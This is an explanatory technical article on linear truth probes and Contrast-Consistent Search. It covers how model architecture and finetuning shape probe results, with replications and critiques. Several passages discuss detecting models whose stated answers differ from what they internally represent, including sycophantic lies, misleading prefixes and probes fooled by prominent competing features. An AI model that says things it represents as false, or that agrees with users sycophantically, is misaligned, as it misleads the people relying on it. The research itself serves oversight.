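# How Model Architecture and Finetuning Affect Truth-Probing Results in Language Models

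## What is a truth probe, and how do the models it is used on differ?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers build truth probes partly because a model's answers can differ from what its internal states represent. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found several models that judged negated statements poorly, even though a probe could decode the truth of those statements almost perfectly from the same models' activations.

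Probing needs access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and the developers of the most capable models don't release theirs. Outsiders can only send these models text and read the replies. Laubrock's study collected answers and confidence ratings from four commercial OpenAI and Anthropic models in a pilot, but did all its probing on models with open weights. Most published evidence therefore comes from substitutes, including text classifiers from around 2020, raw text generators and small chat models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed four chat models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters (individual weights) and left open whether its results hold for larger ones. How well a finding from one kind of model applies to another depends on how the probe works and how the models differ.

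### From a sentence to a vector

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model that Poulis and colleagues focus on, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. If each word and the full stop in "The city of Paris is in France." take one token each, the model computes 256 vectors for that sentence, or about a million numbers, and a truth probe usually reads only one of those vectors.

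### Building a probe from statements about cities

A false version of that sentence is "The city of Paris is in Vietnam." In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a dataset on this template, with one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could score well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

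The first step is to run every statement through the model and store one vector for each. Marks and Tegmark chose the hidden state at the closing full stop because of an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model a prompt asking whether a false statement was true, replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a true version of the prompt, and checked how the answer changed. The replacements that shifted the answer towards "TRUE" included those at the end of the statement. The hidden state at the last word is a riskier choice because it sometimes mostly reflects which country the sentence names.

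Next comes centring: subtract the average of all the stored vectors from each one. Write $\tilde h$ for a centred vector. The simplest way to fit a direction is then the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the mean vector of the true statements, $\mu^{-}$ is the mean vector of the false ones, and $\sigma$ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. The line along $\theta$ is the truth direction.

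Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the true Paris sentence gives (3, 1) while the false one gives (1, 1). Their average is (2, 1), so the centred vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and $\theta$ is (2, 0). A new sentence, "The city of Baghdad is in China.", gives (1.5, 4), which centres to (−0.5, 3). Its score is −1, and $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the probe labels the sentence false. The large second number might track something else about Baghdad, but it doesn't affect the score because the second number in $\theta$ is zero.

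Logistic regression finds its direction by optimisation. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out the standard objective, there for a probe of grammar; for truth only the labels change. The procedure picks weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)$$

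where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first term grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The second penalises large weights. Poulis and colleagues centre the data and drop $b$.

Logistic regression and difference of means can give different truth directions. If some other feature overlaps with truth in the hidden states, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. This may help it separate true statements from false ones, but move it away from the direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measuring how far the model's answer moved towards "true", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means full confidence. For probes trained on the cities dataset in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression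 direction 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. However, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression classifies statements more accurately than difference of means.

Whatever the method, high accuracy on the training statements is very weak evidence that a probe works. Poulis and colleagues train on 1,116 city statements, each represented by 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers than statements, some direction will separate almost any assignment of labels, even a random one, so they hold back 478 statements for testing. Marks and Tegmark hold back 20% and also test on topics absent from the training data. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

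That is hard to explain by anything specific to numbers, but it still leaves some doubt about what the probe tracks because, as Marks and Tegmark point out, simple and uncontroversial statements cannot be used to separate "true" from "widely believed". Another check is the floor, which *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) defines for truth probes as the score a classifier reaches from the wording alone, without the model's activations.

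Both fitting methods need labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a candidate direction without labels. It uses contrast pairs, which attach two opposite answers to the same question. A labelled probe on the same hidden states serves as the supervised ceiling for CCS.

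### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

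$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(h^{+}) > s(h^{-})\big)$$

An AUROC of 1 means the probe scores every true statement above every false one, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. Suppose a probe is tested on a new topic and scores two true statements 0.45 and 0.40, and two false ones 0.30 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels all four false, so its accuracy is 50% even though its AUROC is 1.

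A probe with an AUROC near 0 separates true statements from false ones but gets them backwards, which is different from guessing. Poulis and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." This is probably because those layers represent how closely a city and a country go together, which matches truth until the word "not" appears. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. A result from a single layer can therefore be misleading, even within one model.

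### What each architecture means for a probe

Tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer, attention computes the output for token $i$ as a weighted sum over the tokens $j$ of the text:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,x_j$$

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, sorts architectures by which attention weights they set to zero.

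A decoder-only model, such as GPT or Llama, reads from left to right. It sets $w_{i,j}$ to zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$, and it learns by predicting the next token. The hidden states over "The city of Paris is in" are therefore identical in the true and false Paris sentences, at every layer, because the sentences don't differ up to that point. Only the hidden states over the country and the full stop can reflect whether the statement is true, which is why studies of decoders read the last token, though some average over many tokens instead. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried both and chose the average. Researchers can also easily compare a probe's results with a decoder's own judgment by appending "This statement is:" and comparing the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word.

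In encoder-only models such as BERT and DeBERTa, every token can draw on every other. BERT is trained mainly by hiding 15% of the tokens and predicting them from the text on both sides. The vector for "Paris" can therefore reflect the country that follows it, and information about a sentence's truth could appear at any token. A natural one to probe is the special classification token that BERT adds at the front, because its final vector is used to represent the whole text. However, *BERT* (2018) warns in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is finetuned. Burns and colleagues read the last token in every architecture they tested, which keeps the procedure uniform, but an encoder's last token can draw on no more of the text than any other token.

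The encoder's output is a bigger problem because the encoder predicts hidden words, and where no word is hidden, its best prediction is usually the word already there. To get an answer they could compare with the probe's, Burns and colleagues finetuned their two encoders on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies or contradicts the second. They then used the difference between the probabilities of "implies" and "contradicts" as the model's answer. Comparing an encoder's output with a probe's therefore usually involves a finetuned model.

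In an encoder-decoder model such as T5, the encoder reads the input in both directions, and the decoder writes the output from left to right using the encoder's vectors. Researchers must choose which half to probe, and the choice changes how they feed in the text. To probe decoder states, Burns and colleagues gave the question to the encoder and the candidate answer to the decoder. To probe encoder states, they had to give both to the encoder, because otherwise the two members of a contrast pair would have produced identical vectors. Since the decoder can write out an answer, researchers can again compare the model's answer with the probe's.

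Models rarely differ only in architecture. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier comparisons of encoders and decoders used models that also differed in size, training data and training recipe. They trained matched pairs that differ only in attention and in the prediction task. When models aren't matched this way, a difference in probe results has several possible causes.

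### From base model to chat model

A chat model is a decoder trained in several stages, which most developers describe only in part. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3*, and release the intermediate versions. The models are first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. This produces the base model, which continues the text it is given.

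Post-training turns a base model into one that answers questions. In supervised finetuning the model learns to imitate example responses, in preference tuning it learns to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, including ones that a program can check. The Olmo team used one base model to make an Instruct version that replies directly and a Think version that writes out its reasoning first. They made a third version, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Even the base model had seen the kind of text that post-training uses, because the team deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of its training.

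Finetuning for a single task is a separate and much older practice. To finetune BERT, a researcher adds one output layer and trains all the weights on labelled examples, which produces a different model for each task. UnifiedQA and T0, two encoder-decoders in the study by Burns and colleagues, were further trained on families of tasks, and T0's training covered nine of the ten test datasets. Such training can directly affect a truth probe's results. Labels like "implies" and "contradicts" are close in meaning to "true" and "false", so the finetuning itself may have separated the hidden states for true statements from those for false ones. A chat model's post-training is broader, and much of it concerns style, helpfulness and reasoning.

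### Four senses of "carrying over"

When someone says that a truth-probing result from one model holds for another, the claim can mean at least four things.

*Shared readability* is the weakest standard. It requires only that, in each of the two models being compared, a linear probe trained on that model's own hidden states can separate true statements from false ones. The two probes' directions can be unrelated. Laubrock's probes of negated statements met this standard in all six base models and their post-trained versions.

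*Shared method* means that the same rule for choosing the layer and token, and the same way of fitting the direction, work in both models. This can fail even when readability holds. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes did about as well as logistic regression in the two larger LLaMA-2 models but worse in the smallest.

*Shared weights* means that a probe fitted on one model works on another with the probe's weights unchanged. Testing this may not be possible between unrelated models, because their vectors can differ in length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers per vector and Google's Gemma-2-9b-it has 3,584, so a probe from one does not fit the other without some translation between them. Even if the lengths match, the probe may not work, because nothing makes two separately trained models store the same information in the same coordinates. A probe is more likely to work on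 both a base model and its chat version, since the chat version starts from the base model's weights.

Two models have *shared failures* when probes fail on the same kinds of statement in both. Models could share failures without sharing any probe weights, and their failures can differ even when probes can detect truth in both. Ying and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base version and 0.62 for the chat version, so testing only the base version would have underestimated this weakness in the version people talk to.

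## What happened when one method was tried on encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders?

In 2022, Burns and colleagues ran CCS on six language models: two encoders, one decoder and three encoder-decoders. They used the same test questions throughout, but the results aren't a direct comparison of architectures because the models also differed in size and training, and they didn't probe the same part of the network in every model.

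Burns and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need labels because people can't reliably label questions they can't answer themselves. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to write answers that people rate highly may learn to make mistakes the raters miss. CCS relies instead on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

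### How CCS finds a direction

CCS begins with contrast pairs. For a film review such as "I loved this movie.", the prompt asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative. One copy of the prompt ends with the answer "positive" and the other with "negative". These two texts are $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, and $\phi(x)$ is the hidden state of the last token of a text $x$.

The two hidden states differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and only one of the texts is true. The first difference is large and useless, so CCS removes it by centring the two groups separately:

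$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the mean hidden state of all texts ending in "positive", and $\mu^-$ is the mean for those ending in "negative". Suppose one number in the hidden state is 5 for texts ending in "positive" and 1 for texts ending in "negative", plus 0.5 if the text is true and minus 0.5 if it is false. If half the reviews are positive, the two means are 5 and 1. Subtracting each group's mean from its own texts leaves 0.5 for every true text and −0.5 for every false one. Subtracting the overall mean of 3 from every text would keep the difference of 4 between the two groups.

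A linear probe then turns each centred vector into a probability that the text is true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$. CCS chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average of two losses over all $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big)$$

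The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that gives 0.5 to everything would minimize it. The confidence loss penalizes such a probe by pushing the smaller probability in each pair towards zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to "positive" and 0.2 to "negative", the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a total loss of 0.25.

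The two probabilities rarely add up to exactly 1, so the final prediction averages them:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\big)$$

In the example this gives 0.85, and the probe answers "positive".

CCS splits the answers into two groups without determining which group is true, because a probe that gives high scores to all the right answers and one that gives high scores to all the wrong answers can fit the loss equally well. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on the test set and reported the better accuracy. This uses a little information from the test labels, but it doesn't help a useless probe much. On 400 questions, coin flips scored this way would average about 52%. They also described a way to avoid using labels. If two statements fall in different groups, joining them with "and" should give a false statement, so the group that the combined statement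 falls in is the false one. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### The six models

The encoders were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the decoder was GPT-J, and the encoder-decoders were T5, UnifiedQA and T0. The ten datasets covered review sentiment, the topics of short texts, whether one passage supports another, story endings, questions about a passage, and everyday physical reasoning. Most of these tasks involve classifying or interpreting a text, whereas later work on truth directions used statements about cities and countries.

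Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset, except one that had only 500. They balanced the examples between the two answers, then used 60% to fit the probe and 40% to test it. They worded each dataset's questions in 8 to 13 ways, nine on average. For each fit, they ran CCS from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that again needs no labels.

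They compared CCS with the model's own answers and with a supervised upper bound. The model's own answer is the option it gives the higher probability, and is called zero-shot because the prompt includes no solved examples. Some models strongly favour one option whatever the question, so a calibrated version shifts the threshold until half the predictions go each way. Calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The upper bound is logistic regression trained with labels on the hidden states of both texts in a pair.

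The last column below is CCS's gain over guessing divided by the ceiling's gain over guessing. For UnifiedQA, this is (82.1 − 50) / (89.8 − 50), or 81%.

| Model | Architecture | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) | Share recovered by CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 41% |
| GPT-J | decoder | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 42% |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 62% |
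| T0 | encoder-decoder | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 68% |
| DeBERTa | encoder | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 79% |
| UnifiedQA | encoder-decoder | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 81% |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its training overlapped with the test datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, four percentage points above the calibrated zero-shot answers. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from T5. In RoBERTa, CCS did slightly worse than the model's own zero-shot answers.

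CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording than the models' answers were. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. CCS probes fitted on Amazon reviews also averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, about the same as probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. CCS is therefore unlikely to have relied only on quirks of each dataset, such as which of two labels is more often correct.

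### Architecture, size and training

The models' accuracies don't group by architecture. RoBERTa, an encoder, and GPT-J, a decoder, have the lowest accuracies. They differ by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of up to about 0.8 points that Burns and colleagues estimate for averages of this kind. Another encoder comes within two points of the best encoder-decoder.

The tie between RoBERTa and GPT-J depends on the method. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between the two centred vectors in each pair vary most. PCA averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS. But it scored 65.7% on RoBERTa and 60.8% on GPT-J, so it recovered 53% of the distance to the ceiling on RoBERTa and 38% on GPT-J. It scored 77.0% on DeBERTa, so the gap between the two encoders remained large.

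The supervised ceilings vary less across models than the CCS results. In the five models that Burns and colleagues averaged, the ceilings range from 78.1% to 89.8%, while CCS accuracy ranges from 61.7% to 82.1%. A probe trained with labels could therefore find a good deal of information about the right answer in every architecture, but the models differed more in how well CCS could find it without labels.

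The results don't follow the order of model size either. The study doesn't list the models' sizes, but GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and later replications used versions of T5 and UnifiedQA with 11 billion. Burns and colleagues say they used the second version of DeBERTa, but not which size. The XXLarge model finetuned on MNLI has 1.5 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *DeBERTa* page. If they used that model, an encoder a quarter of GPT-J's size recovered almost twice the share. T5 and UnifiedQA can also be the same size and still differ by more than ten points in CCS accuracy.

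The models also differed in training. GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token. Both encoders had extra training on the MNLI sentence pairs, although in a small test CCS also worked on a version of DeBERTa without it. UnifiedQA is a T5 model trained further on question answering, which is close to what the probe was testing. The table covers only six models, and they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference.

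The probe also read from different points in the network, depending on the model. Burns and colleagues used each model's last layer by default. For encoder-decoders, they used the last layer of either the encoder or the decoder, whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss. This was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. An encoder's last layer is about halfway through the whole network, before the decoder, while GPT-J's last layer comes just before it predicts the next token. So the probed hidden states had different roles in different models, even though they all came from a last layer.

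### The misleading prefix

A second experiment shows why the choice of hidden states matters. Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS would still work when the model's own answers got worse. They began each prompt with a list of questions and absurd answers, one of which placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates its context might then answer the real question wrongly, even if its hidden states still represented the right answer.

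| Model | Zero-shot, normal → prefix (%) | CCS, normal → prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

The prefix had a large effect on the answers of only one model, UnifiedQA, which lost 9.5 points while CCS gained 1.7. The claim that CCS can be accurate when a model's output is not rests on this result. The prefix did little damage to the other five models' answers, so they barely tested whether CCS stays accurate when a model's answers get worse. GPT-J's answers improved. In DeBERTa, CCS lost about three points, while the model's own answers lost less than one.

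On UnifiedQA, CCS was robust to the prefix when fitted to the encoder's hidden states, but not when fitted to the decoder's. When Burns and colleagues used the decoder, the prefix reduced CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, which is close to the fall in the accuracy of the model's own answers.

The prefix may not have worked by misleading the model. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The drop may have come from putting unrelated questions before the prompt, which was an unusual format for UnifiedQA. The researchers did find some evidence that the model imitated the prefix. The absurd prefix contains several numerical answers, and with it UnifiedQA gave more probability to numbers even when asked about a review's sentiment. That looks more like confusion about the form of the answer than a model stating something false while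 representing the truth. They didn't test CCS on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

Roger's (2023) replication, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found a similar weakness near the output of GPT-J. Roger added short phrases after the answer in each contrast pair, so that the last token was no longer the answer. Adding a full stop made no difference. But with a phrase such as "That's right!", CCS on GPT-J's last layer sometimes became much less accurate, while logistic regression on the same layer did not. CCS stayed more accurate when applied eight layers earlier. The added phrases had no effect in UnifiedQA's encoder at either depth.

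Roger tentatively suggests that a decoder builds up abstract information in its middle layers and then, near the end, drops whatever it doesn't need to predict the next token. An encoder has no reason to do this in its last layer, because the decoder still has to use what is there. The logistic regression result fits poorly with this explanation, since it means the information about the right answer was still available in GPT-J's last layer. Perhaps it had only become less prominent, which made it harder to find without labels. Either way, some of GPT-J's poor result in the original table may come from the layer and token that the probe read, rather than from a general weakness of decoders. Bashkansky and colleagues also improved CCS on decoders.

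### How special is the direction?

Roger's replication covered only GPT-J and an 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. One CCS probe fitted to all these datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each. This supports the original claim that CCS finds something shared across tasks.

But Roger also found that untrained probes, which use random directions, averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better of two labellings adds only a couple of points to coin flips, so the right and wrong answers must have been far enough apart in the hidden states for many directions to separate them fairly well. Roger therefore recommended comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. By that standard, the "share recovered" figures in the first table are too high wherever random directions do well, and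 nobody has measured how much they would change for all six models.

Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random directions would do so well in most models. UnifiedQA's training probably makes the right answer unusually prominent, and reviews are among the easiest texts to classify.

In a second test, Roger checked whether CCS finds a unique direction by running it repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, especially in UnifiedQA, where the second direction scored 91% against 92% for the first. But when Roger removed the single direction between the mean of the true texts and the mean of the false ones, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

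A simple case from the discussion of the replication shows how the two findings can both be true. Suppose every true text has the vector (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three numbers separates true from false perfectly, so three perpendicular directions do too. Removing the first number leaves the other two intact. But the difference between the true and false means points along (1, 1, 1), and removing that direction moves every text to the same point.

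Roger concluded from the 20 good candidates that it could be hard to tell which one, if any, corresponds to what the model believes, while Burns thought they might all be versions of the same thing. Many boundaries can separate two groups of points that are far apart, and the differences between them matter only if they classify new cases differently. The replication didn't settle this, because probes with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Burns did agree that CCS is a poor tool for removing truth-related information from a model.

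Roger and Burns also disagreed about how much it mattered that CCS often broke its own consistency rule on new questions, as Roger had found. A probe might give 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.6 to "No", which can't both be right. CCS averages 0.95 with 1 − 0.6 to get 0.675, so the probe still answers "Yes" and may well be correct. On some test sets the CCS loss was above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 every time. Burns cared more about accuracy, and pointed out that new questions can be added to the fitting data because CCS needs no labels for them. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way of sorting answers into two groups, but it is less convincing as support for the idea that the groups track truth because of the consistency rule.

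Roger advised using UnifiedQA for clean CCS results and being wary of GPT models, even though GPT-J was closer than UnifiedQA to the models Roger most wanted to understand. Burns mostly agreed, but suggested adding T5 and a DeBERTa without task finetuning, in case UnifiedQA's extra training had affected the results.

### When something else is more prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) criticized the consistency rule more directly in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that other properties can minimize the CCS loss as well as truth can. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, the probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has zero loss, even if $h$ has nothing to do with the right answer. Its two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence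 loss is zero as well.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe on real hidden states may not be able to compute $h$, and even if one can, training may not find it. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the hidden states, so the researchers inserted competing features into the prompts and checked what the probes picked up.

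The experiments used three models: T5-11B, an encoder-decoder from the original study; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it finetuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a decoder. For the T5 models, the method used the encoder's output. For Chinchilla, it used layer 30 of 80, which avoids the problem with final layers that Roger found. The experiments didn't include an encoder-only model.

In the first test, each text ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. For Chinchilla on film reviews, accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to about 50%. Many CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and PCA also mostly tracked the random word.

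The second test was closer to real text. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion, regardless of the review. This may be because the hidden states represent whether the answer at the end matches what Alice said. Like truth, that feature is present in one member of each contrast pair and absent from the other. Farquhar and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the probe tracks Alice's opinion or only whether two words in the prompt match.

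In the third test, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her classifying topics correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. The fourth test added no competing feature and only varied the instructions before a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Does the probe go wrong? | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL | Chinchilla-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
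| Random final word | Yes on two datasets; no better than chance on the third, even without the word | Less often, but in some CCS runs | Yes on two datasets; mixed on the third |
| Alice's stated opinion | Yes, after one statement | Often, but the opinion has to be repeated | Yes, after one statement |
| Alice's implied opinion | Hard to tell; CCS mainly detects whether the topic is a company | No | Yes, in almost half of the CCS runs |
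| Different instructions | Mostly at chance with any instructions | Less systematic differences | Yes, accuracy depends on the instructions |

The failure therefore appears in both an encoder-decoder and a large decoder, and it isn't limited to CCS. Of the three models, the instruction-finetuned T5 was the most resistant, which Farquhar and colleagues suspect was due to its finetuning. In the third test, PCA stayed mostly accurate on Chinchilla, while almost half of the CCS runs went wrong. Those runs differed only in their random starting points. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs for each test, whereas the original study kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. Their results therefore show how unstable CCS can be, but not exactly what a user following the original method would get.

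Logistic regression trained on labels did well throughout, which suggests that information about the right answer was still in the hidden states. But Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on its training data, so this is weak evidence.

Burns had anticipated part of this criticism. In a post accompanying the original study, he argued that a model would probably represent only a few features that behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and work out which one reflects the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. Neither side has counted these features, but the experiments with Alice show that even one strong competing feature can be enough to mislead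 the method. Adding more consistency rules might not help if Alice's beliefs satisfy them too.

### The same problem in newer decoders

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, later found the same weakness in Llama 3.1, a much newer decoder family than GPT-J (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026). They used base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to test CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and probes trained on easy labelled questions. They chose the layer on which CCS did best on unmodified maths problems.

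*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, reports that the methods performed well on those unmodified problems. This is further evidence that GPT-J's low score in 2022 wasn't due to a fixed property of decoders. Performance fell when the researchers added a competing feature, such as extra punctuation or a character agreeing with one of the solutions, and it fell most for the features that were most prominent to the model.

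They also used statements that already had a competing feature. One dataset contained political claims, each with a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. The prompt stated clearly which of the two the model should judge, but most methods tracked political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. These texts had no inserted word like "Banana", so the objection that Farquhar and colleagues relied on artificial prompts is weaker here.

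Canavan and colleagues also varied how often the right answer was "true" in the fitting data. The original study had balanced its datasets, and CCS depends on that balance. In the earlier example, the number was 5 or 1 depending on the final word. If 90% of the reviews are positive, most texts ending in "positive" are true, so their mean rises to 5.4, while the mean for texts ending in "negative" falls to 0.6. After centring, a positive review gives 0.1 for the right answer and −0.1 for the wrong one, compared with 0.5 and −0.5 in a balanced set. The separation shrinks by four fifths for most of the data, so another feature can dominate more easily.

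Unbalanced data is normal in the settings where a truth probe would be most useful, such as looking for rare malicious actions among harmless ones. When Canavan and colleagues tried to distinguish safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, the unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as answer length. They often did even worse when nearly all the examples were safe.

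## What does finetuning on a task add to what a probe finds?

The two encoders that Burns and colleagues tested had already been finetuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, which is close to judging whether an answer is true. The results therefore don't show what an encoder learns from masked-word training alone. Finetuning on sentence implication could help a probe by adding information to the hidden states or by making existing information easier to find. Accuracy alone rarely distinguishes these effects, but a few comparisons help.

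### Why the encoders had MNLI training

Burns and colleagues finetuned the encoders on MNLI so that the encoders could give answers to compare with those from CCS. CCS didn't need this finetuning, but they ran it on the same finetuned encoders so that both methods would use the same network.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reproduces a typical MNLI example. In the first text, a speaker from St. Louis recalls that the Cardinals were mostly a losing team. The second text is "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." The correct label is "contradiction". To label the pair correctly, a model has to work out whether the second text is true, given the first.

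A contrast pair poses nearly the same problem as MNLI. It contains a review followed by an answer such as "positive", which is true if the review supports it. The format is also similar, because Burns and colleagues put a separator token between the question and the answer, and encoders normally have one between the two sentences of an MNLI pair. A direction that finetuning created to separate "implies" from "contradicts" could therefore also separate true answers from false ones.

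The link isn't completely direct, because an encoder's classifier normally uses the first token of the text, whereas Burns and colleagues probed the last one. MNLI also trains a model to judge whether a text supports a statement, which can differ from whether the statement is true. A passage that places Paris in Vietnam implies that Paris is in Vietnam, so a probe that relied on a direction for textual support would classify the false statement as true.

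### DeBERTa without MNLI

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS depended on DeBERTa's MNLI finetuning by running it on a version trained only to predict masked words. They used Amazon reviews and moved the candidate answer to the middle of the prompt, before the review. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with about 94% for the finetuned version with the usual prompts.

The model's own outputs reached only 71.6%. Burns and colleagues had expected them to be poor, because the prompt hid no words and the last word was no longer the answer. CCS scored 93.7%, 22 points higher, which suggests that it does more than copy the output. That score is also very close to the 94% reached with MNLI finetuning, which suggests that CCS can work on these reviews without MNLI.

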